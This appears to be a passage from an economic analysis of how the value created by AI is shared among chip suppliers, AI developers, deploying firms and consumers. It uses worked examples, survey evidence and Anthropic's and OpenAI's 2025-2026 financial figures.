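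Some suppliers choose to charge less than they could. AI chips accounted for 9% of the output of TSMC's N3 process in 2025, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite projections of 60% for 2026 and 90% for 2027. TSMC has more orders than it can fill, but it rations wafers among its customers instead of raising the price until demand matches supply. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think TSMC and Nvidia are giving up income now so that AI use spreads and they can sell more later. A supplier might also fear that customers will help fund a competitor if it charges them too much.

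When a supplier rations a scarce product instead of raising its price, the extra profit goes to the buyers who receive it. Dylan Patel thinks that a buyer who persuaded ASML to sell one of its most advanced machines for $400 million could resell it for more than $1 billion. If he is right, ASML leaves more than $600 million per machine to its customers. Similarly, underpriced wafers add to Nvidia's profits, and underpriced chips add to the profits of cloud companies. Developers benefit only if the low price reaches them, usually through a long lease.

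### Whether the rent becomes compute

The value that developers lose to suppliers can still pay for compute if suppliers invest it. Suppose data centre owners collect an extra $12.5 million per megawatt on 1,000 megawatts, or $12.5 billion in total. Servers and networking cost roughly $50 million per megawatt, so this would equip 250 megawatts. If the equipment lasts five years, it provides 1,250 megawatt-years of compute, not counting the cost of buildings and power. The developer could have rented 1,000 megawatts for one year with the same money. That is a similar amount of compute, but the owner's takes a year or two to build and is then spread over five years, and the owner decides who uses it.

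Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter, 43% of its net income, and its board has authorised another $227.3 billion of share purchases. Shareholders may or may not invest that money in data centres. Nvidia doesn't own chip factories, so it expands production mainly by promising to buy what its suppliers make, which gives them a good reason to build. These commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, as secwatch.observer reported. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $118 billion of its cloud customers' obligations, according to CFi's *GPU rental demand proves more resilient than expected* (2026).

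Chip factories cost little compared with the revenue they support. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel estimated that $6 billion of factory investment can produce a gigawatt of AI chips every year. Over five years, the first gigawatt works for five years, the second for four, and so on, for a total of 15 gigawatt-years. He assumed that a gigawatt earns $100 billion a year, which is generous for 2026 and gives a total of $1.5 trillion. If only 40% of the compute serves customers, and that share earns $50 million per megawatt a year, the total is $300 billion, still 50 times the factory investment.

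This ratio suggests that a lack of money in the AI industry as a whole does not limit the number of factories, though it is not the return on a factory, because the same revenue also has to pay for servers, buildings, power and research. The factories depend on ASML's circuit-printing (lithography) machines, which need mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss. Dylan Patel said Zeiss now plans to make enough mirrors for 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, which is more than it thought necessary earlier in 2026 but still fewer than the demand for AI would justify.

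Dwarkesh Patel found it hard to believe that a bottleneck so cheap to remove could last when so much revenue depends on removing it. Dylan Patel agreed that $10 billion would get Zeiss to expand faster, but someone would have to make similar offers throughout the supply chain, and he doesn't expect that before 2029. He compares the chain to a whip because a change at one end takes a long time to reach the other. Until the whole chain responds, a cloud company that reinvests its rent may only drive up the price of the chips it wants to buy, which passes the money to a supplier one step closer to the bottleneck.

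CFi notes a worry that chip production may soon exceed what data centres can install, which would move the bottleneck from chips to data centres. The owners of buildings with enough electricity would then collect the scarcity rent that chip makers collect now.

### Outbidding other users

High compute prices don't necessarily stop the leading developers from growing. Dylan Patel argues on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic and OpenAI can outbid everyone else because they earn more per megawatt. He estimates that they are taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and will take 40% to 50% in 2027. A company that hosts an open-weight model and earns $15 million per megawatt cannot match a bid of $25 million. Its chips go to the developer, which can grow even if nobody builds new compute.

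Recent history gives the argument some support. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the two companies together used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. It also estimates that OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year while the world's tripled. In its illustration, two developers that start with a combined 20% share and grow at those rates would double their share in two and a half years and have about 80% within five.

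But developers that outbid everyone else raise the price of their own compute. Dylan Patel thinks they would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to take 70% of the supply in 2028, and suggests they could afford $50 million if each megawatt serving customers earned $100 million. At that price, half of a developer's compute would have to serve customers to cover the cost of compute alone. He expects the share serving customers to fall below today's 40%, so the developer would also need older, cheaper leases, outside finance, or well over $100 million from each megawatt serving customers. But he expects revenue per megawatt to stall if safety concerns or regulation keep developers from releasing their best models. Google, Meta and Amazon may also refuse to sell enough of their compute for developers to reach 70%, at any likely price.

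A developer's compute equals its share of the world's compute multiplied by the world total, and outbidding other buyers directly raises only the share. When OpenAI's computing power quadrupled as the world's tripled, a factor of 3 came from the growing total and a factor of 1.33 from OpenAI's larger share. The larger share can speed up frontier research, since chips once used to recommend videos or run other companies' models are now used for experiments, but it also displaces that other work. Once the leading developers have 80% of the world's compute, they could increase their own compute by at most another 25% by outbidding the remaining users.

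## What deploying firms and consumers keep

When a developer charges $20 for a tax return that used to take $100 of an employee's time, $80 is left for the tax firm, its staff and its customers. How they divide it doesn't change the developer's capture share at first, but it affects how much AI work people buy and who would bear the increase if the developer later raised its price.

### Following a saving through the tax firm

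Suppose each return used to cost the firm $150: $100 for the employee's time and $50 for everything else, including a normal profit for the owners. With AI it costs $70. In a competitive industry the fee was already down to $150, so the first firm to adopt AI makes an extra $80 on each return until rivals adopt AI and undercut its fee. Once the fee reaches $70, customers get the whole saving.

Now suppose the firm is the only one in town. At a fee of $250 it sells 1,000 returns a year, and every $1 off the fee brings in 10 more customers. The most profitable fee was $250 when a return cost $150 to prepare, and it is $210 now that a return costs $70. The firm passes on $40 of the $80 saving because each extra customer now brings in more profit, and it keeps the other $40. If a lower fee attracted nobody new, it would keep all $80.

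Staff who are hard to replace can claim part of the firm's $40. In the last row of the table, the accountants who check the AI's work negotiate a share of profits worth $30 a return.

| Situation | Customers | Firm | Staff | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm to adopt AI in a competitive industry | $0 | $80 | $0 | Rivals adopt AI |
| Competitive industry, all firms using AI | $80 | $0 | $0 | AI becomes more expensive |
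| Only firm in town | $40 | $40 | $0 | A rival opens, or customers do their own returns with a chatbot |
| Only firm in town, with staff who are hard to replace | $40 | $10 | $30 | The firm finds other staff, or a rival opens |

Staff in the competitive industry have much less to bargain over. A firm that paid them $30 more per return would have to charge $100 while its rivals charged $70, unless a union won the same raise at every firm.

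The developer does better when its customers compete. With the same demand, a competitive industry would sell 2,800 returns at $70, while the only firm in town sells 1,400 at $210. At $20 a return, the developer earns $56,000 from the competitive industry and $28,000 from the only firm in town. Unless rival developers offered the tax firms a good alternative, it could also raise its price to $40, which would push the competitive fee up to $90 and take back some of what taxpayers gained.

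*Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) uses US industry accounts to compare the quarter of industries that use AI most with the rest. In 2022 and 2023, prices in the AI-intensive industries grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly, relative to the others, than earlier trends implied. Labour's share of costs also fell in those industries, while the shares of capital and materials rose.

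We would expect this if customers gained and workers did not, but AI probably didn't cause most of it, because ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and few firms could have cut costs so much by 2023. The price result also holds for the industries that used AI most in 2018, before generative AI was in wide use. High inflation in those years may have affected the two groups differently, and Highfill and Samuels do not claim that AI caused the difference.

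There is little sign yet that workers are capturing a large share of the value as pay. Imas's research review, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, reports clear gains on many individual tasks, but also studies that found no change in hours or wages.

### Paying people to give up AI

Most people who use chatbots pay nothing, so prices are a poor measure of what the service is worth to them. Economists can instead ask how much people would have to be paid to give it up.

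*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for one month in return for a payment. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. The share who refused each offer gives a demand curve. The median valuation is the offer that half of users would accept, and the mean is the area under the curve up to $500.

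People offered money to give up a paid service take into account that they would also stop paying for it. The minimum payment they require therefore equals their consumer surplus, as Nguyen explains in *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that tracks the results. The total value of the service is this surplus plus what they pay for it.

A March 2026 survey with 1,908 usable responses gave a mean surplus of $124.50 per user per month and a median of $11.48. Multiplying the mean by 115 million users and 12 months gives a total surplus of $172 billion a year. The July 2025 survey, with 1,491 responses, gave a mean of $98 a month and a total of $116 billion a year.

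Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson of $97 billion for 2024. That estimate used the same $98 but only 82 million users, according to Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025). The latest estimate, for July 2026, is $183 billion. All the growth since March came from new users, because the average value per user fell slightly even as the models improved.

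The table lists these figures beside developers' revenue. The last column divides revenue by the sum of revenue and surplus, which roughly estimates the share of consumer AI's value that developers capture.

| Period | US consumer surplus, per year | Developers' revenue, per year | Implied capture share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $97 billion | $7 billion (US generative AI revenue of four companies) | 7% |
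| July 2025 | $116 billion | $14 billion (worldwide, forecast for 2025) | 11% |
| July 2026 | $183 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI's consumer business, worldwide) | 10% |

The revenue figures aren't closely comparable with the surplus. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took the 2025 figure from a forecast by the research firm Gartner and treat it as an upper limit because it covers the whole world. The 2026 figure is calculated from IT Home's *OpenAI's business revenue has overtaken its consumer revenue, Friar says* (2026), which put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $40 billion, with slightly less than half coming from consumers. The 2026 figure includes OpenAI's foreign customers but leaves out every other developer.

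The surplus is uncertain too. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and the value created depends on what they would pay. Someone who refuses $200 to go without a chatbot for a month may not have $200 a month to spend on one. Nearly half of the respondents also used AI at work, so some of the surplus may come from tools that their employers pay for. Both problems make the capture share look too low.

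The $500 limit has the opposite effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that 12% of respondents refused even that much. If all of them had held out for $1,000, the mean would have been about $60 higher and the yearly total about $83 billion higher. A tenth is therefore a reasonable guess for the consumer capture share, but the true figure could easily be half or twice that. (Brynjolfsson and colleagues liken their result to Nordhaus's low average, but he measured profits above a normal return, not revenue.)

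The difference between the mean and median valuations also limits what developers can charge. Half of users would give up every AI tool for less than $12 a month, so an extra $12 charge would drive away at least half of them even if every developer imposed it. A developer that raised its price alone would probably lose more, since its users could switch to a competitor. Respondents used 2.6 AI products on average, and users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly from one another in how much they valued AI.

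### What firms report

Surveys of firms have found less impressive results. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no impact from it over the previous three years. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and found gains in labour productivity that varied by sector. Both results could be right if a minority of firms gained a lot. The surveys were done too early to cover most of the growth in AI use during 2026.

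Firms that use AI more widely tend to perform better, as Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). But well-run firms may be quicker to adopt AI and would have done better anyway.

*Who Uses AI for Pricing?* (Adams, Liu and Miller, 2026) links AI more directly to profits. The study used job advertisements to identify firms that set prices with AI, and concluded that adopting it helped firms grow faster and become more profitable. But unlike AI that saves labour by preparing a tax return, pricing software can raise a firm's profits by finding customers who will pay more, which moves value from customers to the firm.

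### Why faster work may not be worth paying for

AI has probably changed software development more than any other kind of work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compares programmers who adopted AI tools with others who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

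| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

People still have to review the code and decide when to release it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at each stage. An elasticity of zero would mean the two are useful only in fixed proportions, so at 0.25 a large increase in code adds little without more human effort.

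The gains shrink again when the software reaches users. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps did not increase. The share that received fewer than ten ratings within three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, which may be where banks and trading firms gain most. It also predicts that the bottleneck will ease as AI takes over more of the later stages.

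A developer can charge only for gains that its customer can use. Suppose a programmer costs $150,000 a year and spends 40% of the time writing code. AI that doubles coding speed frees 20% of the programmer's time, worth $30,000. If reviewing the extra code uses up half of this, $15,000 is left. If the firm also spends $5,000 a year on training and new procedures, it will pay at most $10,000 for the AI. If the programmer instead spends all the freed time waiting for colleagues to approve the code, the firm will pay nothing, though a study of coding speed would measure the same gain in each case.

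The v in the growth formula depends on the $10,000 figure. Estimating that figure from coding speed alone might give $150,000, the cost of a second programmer, which would make the estimated capture share far too low.

Some of the missing value may arrive later. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) describes the "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend on reorganising and training, and their measured productivity stagnates or falls before it rises. The same firm might pay $15,000 once it no longer has to spend the $5,000, even if the AI is no better. Revenue can also understate the benefits, for example when employees produce better work in less time but the firm's prices stay the same.

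### Whether users gain more than developers

Patel's claim that users receive most of the value may still hold for some firms, even if most have seen no effect. His examples on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jane Street and Meta, are not typical firms. Both employ many engineers and can put a dollar value on small improvements. Patel suggested that Meta uses the models to improve its advertising algorithms and keep people on its apps for longer, perhaps by 5%. If a company earned $100 billion a year from advertising and AI raised this by 1%, it would gain $1 billion. It would still be hard to know how much of that came from the purchased model and how much from the company's own engineers and data.

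Patel compares users' gains with developers' profits rather than their revenue, so we can't calculate the capture share from his examples. To do that, we would need to know how much more each customer would have paid.

Jane Street's gains also come partly at the expense of other traders. It might make $100 million from a model its rivals lack and very little once they all have it. The $100 million measures what Jane Street would pay, but we can't multiply it by the number of trading firms to find AI's value to the industry.

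A proper test of how much deploying firms keep would need data on each firm's spending on each developer's models and its profits before and after it got access, compared with similar firms that got access later. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) provides part of this data by linking AI spending recorded by the payments company Ramp to workforce data for 21,559 US firms. Employment grew by about 10% after adoption at the firms that spent most on AI, and did not change significantly at those that spent little. Profit data for the same firms would help show whether the heavy spenders gained more than they paid.

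Developers could get better evidence by offering customers random discounts and recording how much they buy at each price. They could then estimate a demand curve without guessing what AI did to a customer's profits. But a developer has little reason to publish the results, since rivals and customers would learn how much it could charge.

### How developers try to take more

Developers usually charge businesses by the token, so revenue grows with use. The OECD notes that a customer's bill can rise even while token prices fall, because agents use so many tokens. But a million tokens cost the same whether they produce a birthday poem or a trading strategy, so the customers who gain the most from them keep most of that gain. Customers can also limit what they pay by capping their use or sending simple jobs to a cheaper model.

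Charging for results ties the price more closely to value. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Annual Recurring Revenue Tripled to $20 Billion in 2025*, Friar said that licensing, agreements based on intellectual property and outcome-based pricing "will share in the value created" in fields such as drug discovery. In the tax example, the developer might charge $30 for each return that the tax office accepts and nothing for the rest.

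The developer then has to pay for failures. If each attempt at a tax return uses $5 of compute and half of them fail, each successful return costs $10. Customers with easy returns may prefer to pay a rival $20 for every attempt, leaving the developer with the hard ones. The two sides also have to agree on what counts as success, which is simpler for a tax return than for legal advice. With a new drug, the payment might arrive ten years later, too late to fund next year's compute.

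Developers also sell different versions to different buyers. Google's subscriptions cost $19.99 and $249.99 a month, according to PYMNTS's *The Revenue Models Behind Today's Top AI Platforms*, and OpenAI offers one at $8. Suppose 90 people would pay $10 for a chatbot and 10 would pay $200. The best single price is $200, which brings in $2,000. Two versions could bring in $2,900, the full value to all 100 people.

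This works only if the 10 heavy users don't choose the cheap version. If the cheap version is worth $150 to them, they gain $140 by buying it for $10, so they will pay at most $60 for the premium version. Revenue falls to $1,500, less than the developer would earn by selling only to them. A developer can protect the premium price by limiting the cheap version, but then a rival with a better cheap version can win those customers.

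Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from users who pay nothing. Nearly 100 million of its 1.2 billion weekly users were paying in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sun (2026), in *OpenAI's third-quarter revenue reportedly tops 67 billion yuan*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the company's advertising revenue at an annualised $1 billion by the end of August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported that the rate reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday, though holiday shopping probably inflated it. Even at that rate, advertising brings in less than $3 a year for each free user.

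In April, OpenAI was projecting $100 billion of advertising revenue in 2030 from 2.75 billion weekly users, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That would be about $36 per user, and OpenAI would have to win much of it from Google, Meta and other established sellers. Advertisers also pay for the chance to sell something, so a conversation about choosing a laptop can earn more from advertising than one about understanding a medical diagnosis, even if the second is worth far more to the user.

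OpenAI now seems to want more money from its existing users. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) relays a report that the company has told employees to prioritize short-term revenue over attracting more users.

Developers can also use speed to charge more to customers who will pay more. Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Jane Street has an exclusive contract for an "Ultrafast" mode of GPT-5.6. A trading firm may pay a lot to get an answer a few seconds earlier, while most office workers would hardly notice the difference. Faster service generally takes more compute per token, because each chip handles fewer requests at once. OpenAI also uses the fast mode for its own research, where Patel thinks it is worth more than it is to outside customers.

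A customer will pay more for exclusive access to a model, but the developer then can't sell it to other customers. Suppose a model is worth $100 million to a trading firm that has it alone, and $5 million to each firm if they all have it. With 10 firms, the developer can earn up to $100 million from an exclusive contract but only $50 million by selling to everyone. With 30 firms, selling to everyone could bring in $150 million. Regulators may also object to exclusive contracts, since the OECD warns that selective access to the best models could favour large, established companies.

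Finally, a developer can sell finished services in competition with its own customers. If it prepared tax returns itself while other firms still used human labour, it could charge just under $150. After $50 of other costs and $5 of compute, it would keep almost $95 a return instead of $15. But once the other firms can buy a similar model for $20, competition pushes the fee down to $70, and the developer again keeps $15 after the same costs.

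To keep the larger margin, the developer would have to withhold its best model from tax firms and hope that no rival sold them an equally good one. It would lose its sales to those firms, and other customers might switch to a developer less likely to compete with them. It would also need tax experts, a sales force and insurance against mistakes. According to Patel, companies that build applications on other developers' models have created very little value so far, so taking over their business might not add much revenue.

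## What developers earned and reinvested in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's quarterly accounts show what its customers paid and what it spent on compute, so we can check whether those payments cover the compute. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock market listing, extends the figures to the end of September. The 2026 results are unaudited.

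### Revenue and compute by quarter

The figures below come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, Parekh and Rijo, or follow from theirs by subtraction. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Period | Revenue | Compute | Revenue per $1 of compute | All other costs | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 1.2 | 2.3 | $0.50 | 0.9 | −2.1 |
| January–March 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | $1.40 | 3.0 | −1.7 |
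| April–June 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.08 | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| July–September 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | $1.72 | 7.7 | −0.6 |

Revenue per dollar of compute is the growth factor before other costs. Anthropic's was still only 0.68 in the third quarter of 2025, so the company could not have kept its existing compute without outside finance. By early 2026 it was above 1. Anthropic's compute bill was also growing quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the 2023 bill at $433 million, less than a twentieth of the bill for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

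By Downing's reading of the filing, less than a third of first-half compute served customers, which allows a rough estimate of gross margin. If the share was exactly a third in each quarter, serving customers cost $1.9 billion in the second quarter and $3.3 billion in the third, for gross margins of 84% and 81%. If it was 40%, Dylan Patel's rule of thumb, the margins were 81% and 77%. Customer support and payment fees would lower all four margins somewhat. If a third of compute served customers, the remaining $3.7 billion in the second quarter and $6.6 billion in the third went to research and training.

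These margins are much higher than analysts expected. Before the public filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. Even if we counted all of Anthropic's research compute as a cost of serving customers, its margin on compute would have been 52%.

### The second-quarter profit and the third-quarter loss

Anthropic made a profit in only one of the last seven quarters, the second quarter of 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Revenue rose by $6.8 billion from the first quarter, while compute costs rose by $2.2 billion and other costs by $2.0 billion. In the third quarter, revenue rose by another $5.4 billion, but compute costs rose by $4.3 billion and other costs by $2.6 billion.

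Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on the $5.0 billion it spent on compute under short-term contracts, about half of its total compute bill, and on $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion. The charges used no cash, so they did not reduce what Anthropic could spend on chips.

The short-term contracts did use cash. Anthropic said they cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones but did not say how much. Paying 11% less for this capacity would have eliminated the operating loss. If Anthropic paid twice the long-term price, as SpaceX's rents suggest, the premium was $2.5 billion, and without it the quarter would have ended with an operating profit of $1.9 billion.

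Buying expensive capacity for a few months when demand arrives early does not necessarily weaken a developer's ability to finance itself. Nolan reported that Anthropic expects to replace its short-term contracts with cheaper long-term capacity. But if demand keeps exceeding what the data centres can supply, Anthropic will have to keep paying the higher price.

### Which figure to compare with the value created

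Anthropic's net loss in the third quarter was $23.3 billion, about 41 times its operating loss. Of that, $21.9 billion came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, although *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributed the loss largely to computing costs. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. When the company's valuation rises, those shares become more valuable, and the company records the increase as a loss even though it pays nobody. Anthropic's reported loss was therefore larger because investors valued the company more highly.

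Reported revenue also depends on how a developer counts sales made through other companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to Anthropic and sell its models to their own cloud customers. Suppose a customer pays Amazon $100 to use Claude and Amazon keeps $20. If Anthropic counts as the seller, it records $100 of revenue and a $20 cost. If Amazon counts as the seller, Anthropic records $80 of revenue. Anthropic has $80 either way, but the first method gives a higher capture share. In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Futurum Group expected regulators and investors to examine this choice closely.

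The period a revenue figure covers matters especially for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Dario Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic's revenue grew from $1 billion to between $9 billion and $10 billion during 2025, but the company recorded only $4.6 billion for the year. His figures match annualised revenue at the end of 2024 and 2025, which extrapolates recent sales to 12 months.

The table shows how much these choices matter if Anthropic's users would pay at most $270 billion a year for its models at the scale of late 2026. The reseller row shows the case in which half of sales go through cloud companies that keep 20%.

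| Figure used for Anthropic | Amount per year | Apparent share of $270 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the 12 months to September 2026 | $35 billion | 13% |
| Third-quarter revenue × 4 | $68 billion | 25% |
| The same, after payments to resellers | $61 billion | 23% |
| Sacra's estimate of annualised revenue at the end of October | $80 billion | 30% |
| Third-quarter operating result × 4 | −$2 billion | −1% |
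| Third-quarter net result × 4 | −$93 billion | −35% |

Only the first four rows are capture shares. The first is too low because it compares sales over the whole year, which were smaller for most of it, with the value created at the end of the year. The last two rows are profit shares. The net loss doesn't measure how much customers paid.

### How much compute growth revenue could pay for

The calculation of reinvestable revenue below makes three assumptions:

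- A third of compute served customers in every quarter.
- Other running costs are revenue minus compute minus Anthropic's adjusted operating profit. The adjusted figure leaves out stock-based pay and charitable contributions.
- Each quarter's revenue pays for the next quarter's compute.

Amounts are again in billions of dollars, and some do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
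|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute to serve customers | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Other running costs | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Reinvestable revenue | 1.7 | 5.9 | 9.1 |
| Research compute already in use | 2.3 | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| Left for additional compute | −0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Rise in the compute bill next quarter | 2.2 | 4.3 | – |
| Fraction of that rise revenue could have paid for | 0% | 51% | – |

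Revenue could therefore have paid for about half (51%) of the increase in compute spending between the second and third quarters, and for none of the increase before that. The 51% doesn't depend on how compute was split between customers and research, because Anthropic has to pay for both before it can add more. It would fall to 23% if Anthropic had paid its stock-based compensation in cash, since only its $1.0 billion operating profit would have been left. Other running costs also include researchers' salaries, which arguably belong with research. Moving them there would raise reinvestable revenue but leave the 51% unchanged.

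Part of the $4.3 billion increase in Anthropic's compute bill came from higher prices rather than more compute. If short-term capacity cost twice as much as long-term capacity and Anthropic used none of it in the second quarter, its bill at long-term prices rose by only $1.8 billion. The $2.2 billion left over from the second quarter would have covered that. Assuming no short-term capacity in the second quarter understates the increase, however, because Anthropic had already begun renting from SpaceX by then.

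The share of compute that revenue can cover depends just as much on the delay between earning money and spending it. With no delay, Anthropic's revenue covered its whole compute bill in the first nine months of 2026, when its operations generated $6.6 billion in cash after paying for compute. If the delay is a year, the $1.4 billion of revenue from the third quarter of 2025 covered only about a seventh of the compute bill in the third quarter of 2026.

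A shorter delay also lets the loop compound more often. If Anthropic could reinvest every quarter at the rates calculated earlier, 39% for the second quarter and 26% for the third, its compute would grow 3.8-fold a year at the first rate and 2.5-fold at the second. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year. If each round of reinvestment took a year instead, its compute would grow by only 39% or 26% a year. Developers can rent existing chips within weeks but have to wait much longer for new data centres, so the true pace lies between these cases.

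The third-quarter figure also implies that Anthropic could have paid for its existing compute and still broken even with a capture share about a fifth lower, whatever that share was, if its other costs had stayed at the same fraction of revenue. For example, if its capture share was 25%, it would have broken even at about 20%.

Anthropic has spent little of the money it raised from investors. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion, most of it in the first half of 2026, and it still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. But its accounts understate the cost of expanding compute, because suppliers often pay for the chips and buildings first. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt that other companies raised for one of Anthropic's building programmes.

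### Profitable models in a loss-making company

Amodei argues that each model can earn back its training cost while the company loses money, because the next model costs several times more to train. Suppose a developer trains a model for $2 billion. The next year the model brings in $6 billion and costs $2 billion to serve, leaving $4 billion, twice its training cost. But in the same year the developer spends $8 billion training the next model. The table continues this example, with amounts in billions of dollars.

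| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of serving it | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 | −4 |
| 3 | 24 | 8 | 32 | −16 |
| 4, if training costs stop rising | 96 | 32 | 32 | +32 |

Every model makes the same return, yet the losses quadruple until the developer stops increasing its training budget. If T is what the current model cost to train, G is its gross profit divided by T, and g is the cost of the next model divided by T, then:

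Company's result = T × (G − g)

The company loses money whenever training costs grow faster than models repay them. In the example G is 2 and g is 4.

Anthropic's 2025 results fit this pattern. An anonymous *Private Company Research Note* lists leaked figures of a 40% gross margin and $4.1 billion of training spending for the year. On revenue of $4.6 billion, that margin gives a gross profit of $1.8 billion. If Anthropic's compute spending quadrupled in 2024, it came to about $1.7 billion for all purposes, so the models trained that year roughly earned back their compute. But the company spent more than twice as much training their successors. The leaked figures imply a total compute bill of $6.9 billion for 2025. Quadrupling the 2024 figure again gives the same amount, which makes a weak source somewhat more credible.

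In 2026 Anthropic recovered its spending on research compute much faster. It spent about $6.0 billion on research compute in the first half of the year, and in the third quarter alone it had $9.1 billion left after serving customers and paying its other running costs. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, found that models no more than six months old brought in over 80% of revenue. At that share, these models account for about $7.3 billion of the $9.1 billion, which is still more than the first half's research compute, though some of the work behind them was done in 2025.

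The other half of Amodei's argument fits 2026 less well. Anthropic's research compute nearly tripled between the first and third quarters, but the company still made an adjusted operating profit. Income from its models was outpacing the rise in their costs.

Azhar's figure also weakens the argument as a defence of losses, because it supports the view that some research spending only keeps existing customers. A calculation that charges each model only for its own training costs omits this spending, and may also omit failed experiments and models the developer never released. The more of this research we charge to successful models, the less profitable they look.

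### Commitments and cash

Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $282 billion of this is for Google's chips, of which roughly $161 billion is for leases through Broadcom and $121.3 billion goes to Google's cloud business.

| Due | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
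| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion | $30 billion |

At third-quarter rates, Anthropic was spending $39 billion a year on compute. If other running costs take 27% of revenue, it needs about $96 billion a year in revenue to cover the first row without using its savings. That is 41% above its third-quarter revenue rate and about 20% above Sacra's estimate for the end of October. Covering the second row would require about $159 billion a year. Williams's expectation of hundreds of billions is still reasonable, because the company will probably order more. If its compute spending kept quadrupling each year, it would spend about $101 billion in the first 12 months, well above the $69.8 billion it has committed.

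Anthropic could pay the first year's commitments out of its savings even if revenue collapsed. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion. The later payments depend much more on future revenue, and customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of that, less than Anthropic earned in the third quarter. Rubio-Licht quotes Anthropic's warning that customers mostly pay as they use its models, often without long-term contracts. Five customers provided about a quarter of revenue.

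Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and its ability to pay these bills depends partly on why. Mowshowitz thought its models had temporarily fallen behind in practical quality and expected growth to pick up again. Williams thinks demand for its coding tools may be nearing saturation. A better model could restore growth if Mowshowitz is right, but if demand is nearing saturation, Anthropic would have to sell tools for other kinds of work.

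### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI has published far less. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites OpenAI's audited results for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, for an operating loss of $20.9 billion. Its net loss was $60.4 billion, so most of it, as with Anthropic, came from outside the business of developing and selling AI.

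Close to half of OpenAI's costs, about $17 billion, went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. That was more than OpenAI's entire revenue. Some of the money may have paid for things other than compute, and the reported figures don't separate research from serving customers, so we cannot calculate reinvestable revenue as we did for Anthropic. But OpenAI had no revenue left for additional compute, so investors paid for all of its growth in 2025 and for part of the compute it already had.

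| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Annualised revenue in mid-2026 | $65 billion (July) | Over $40 billion (August) |
| Growth in compute spending | 4 times a year | 3 times a year |
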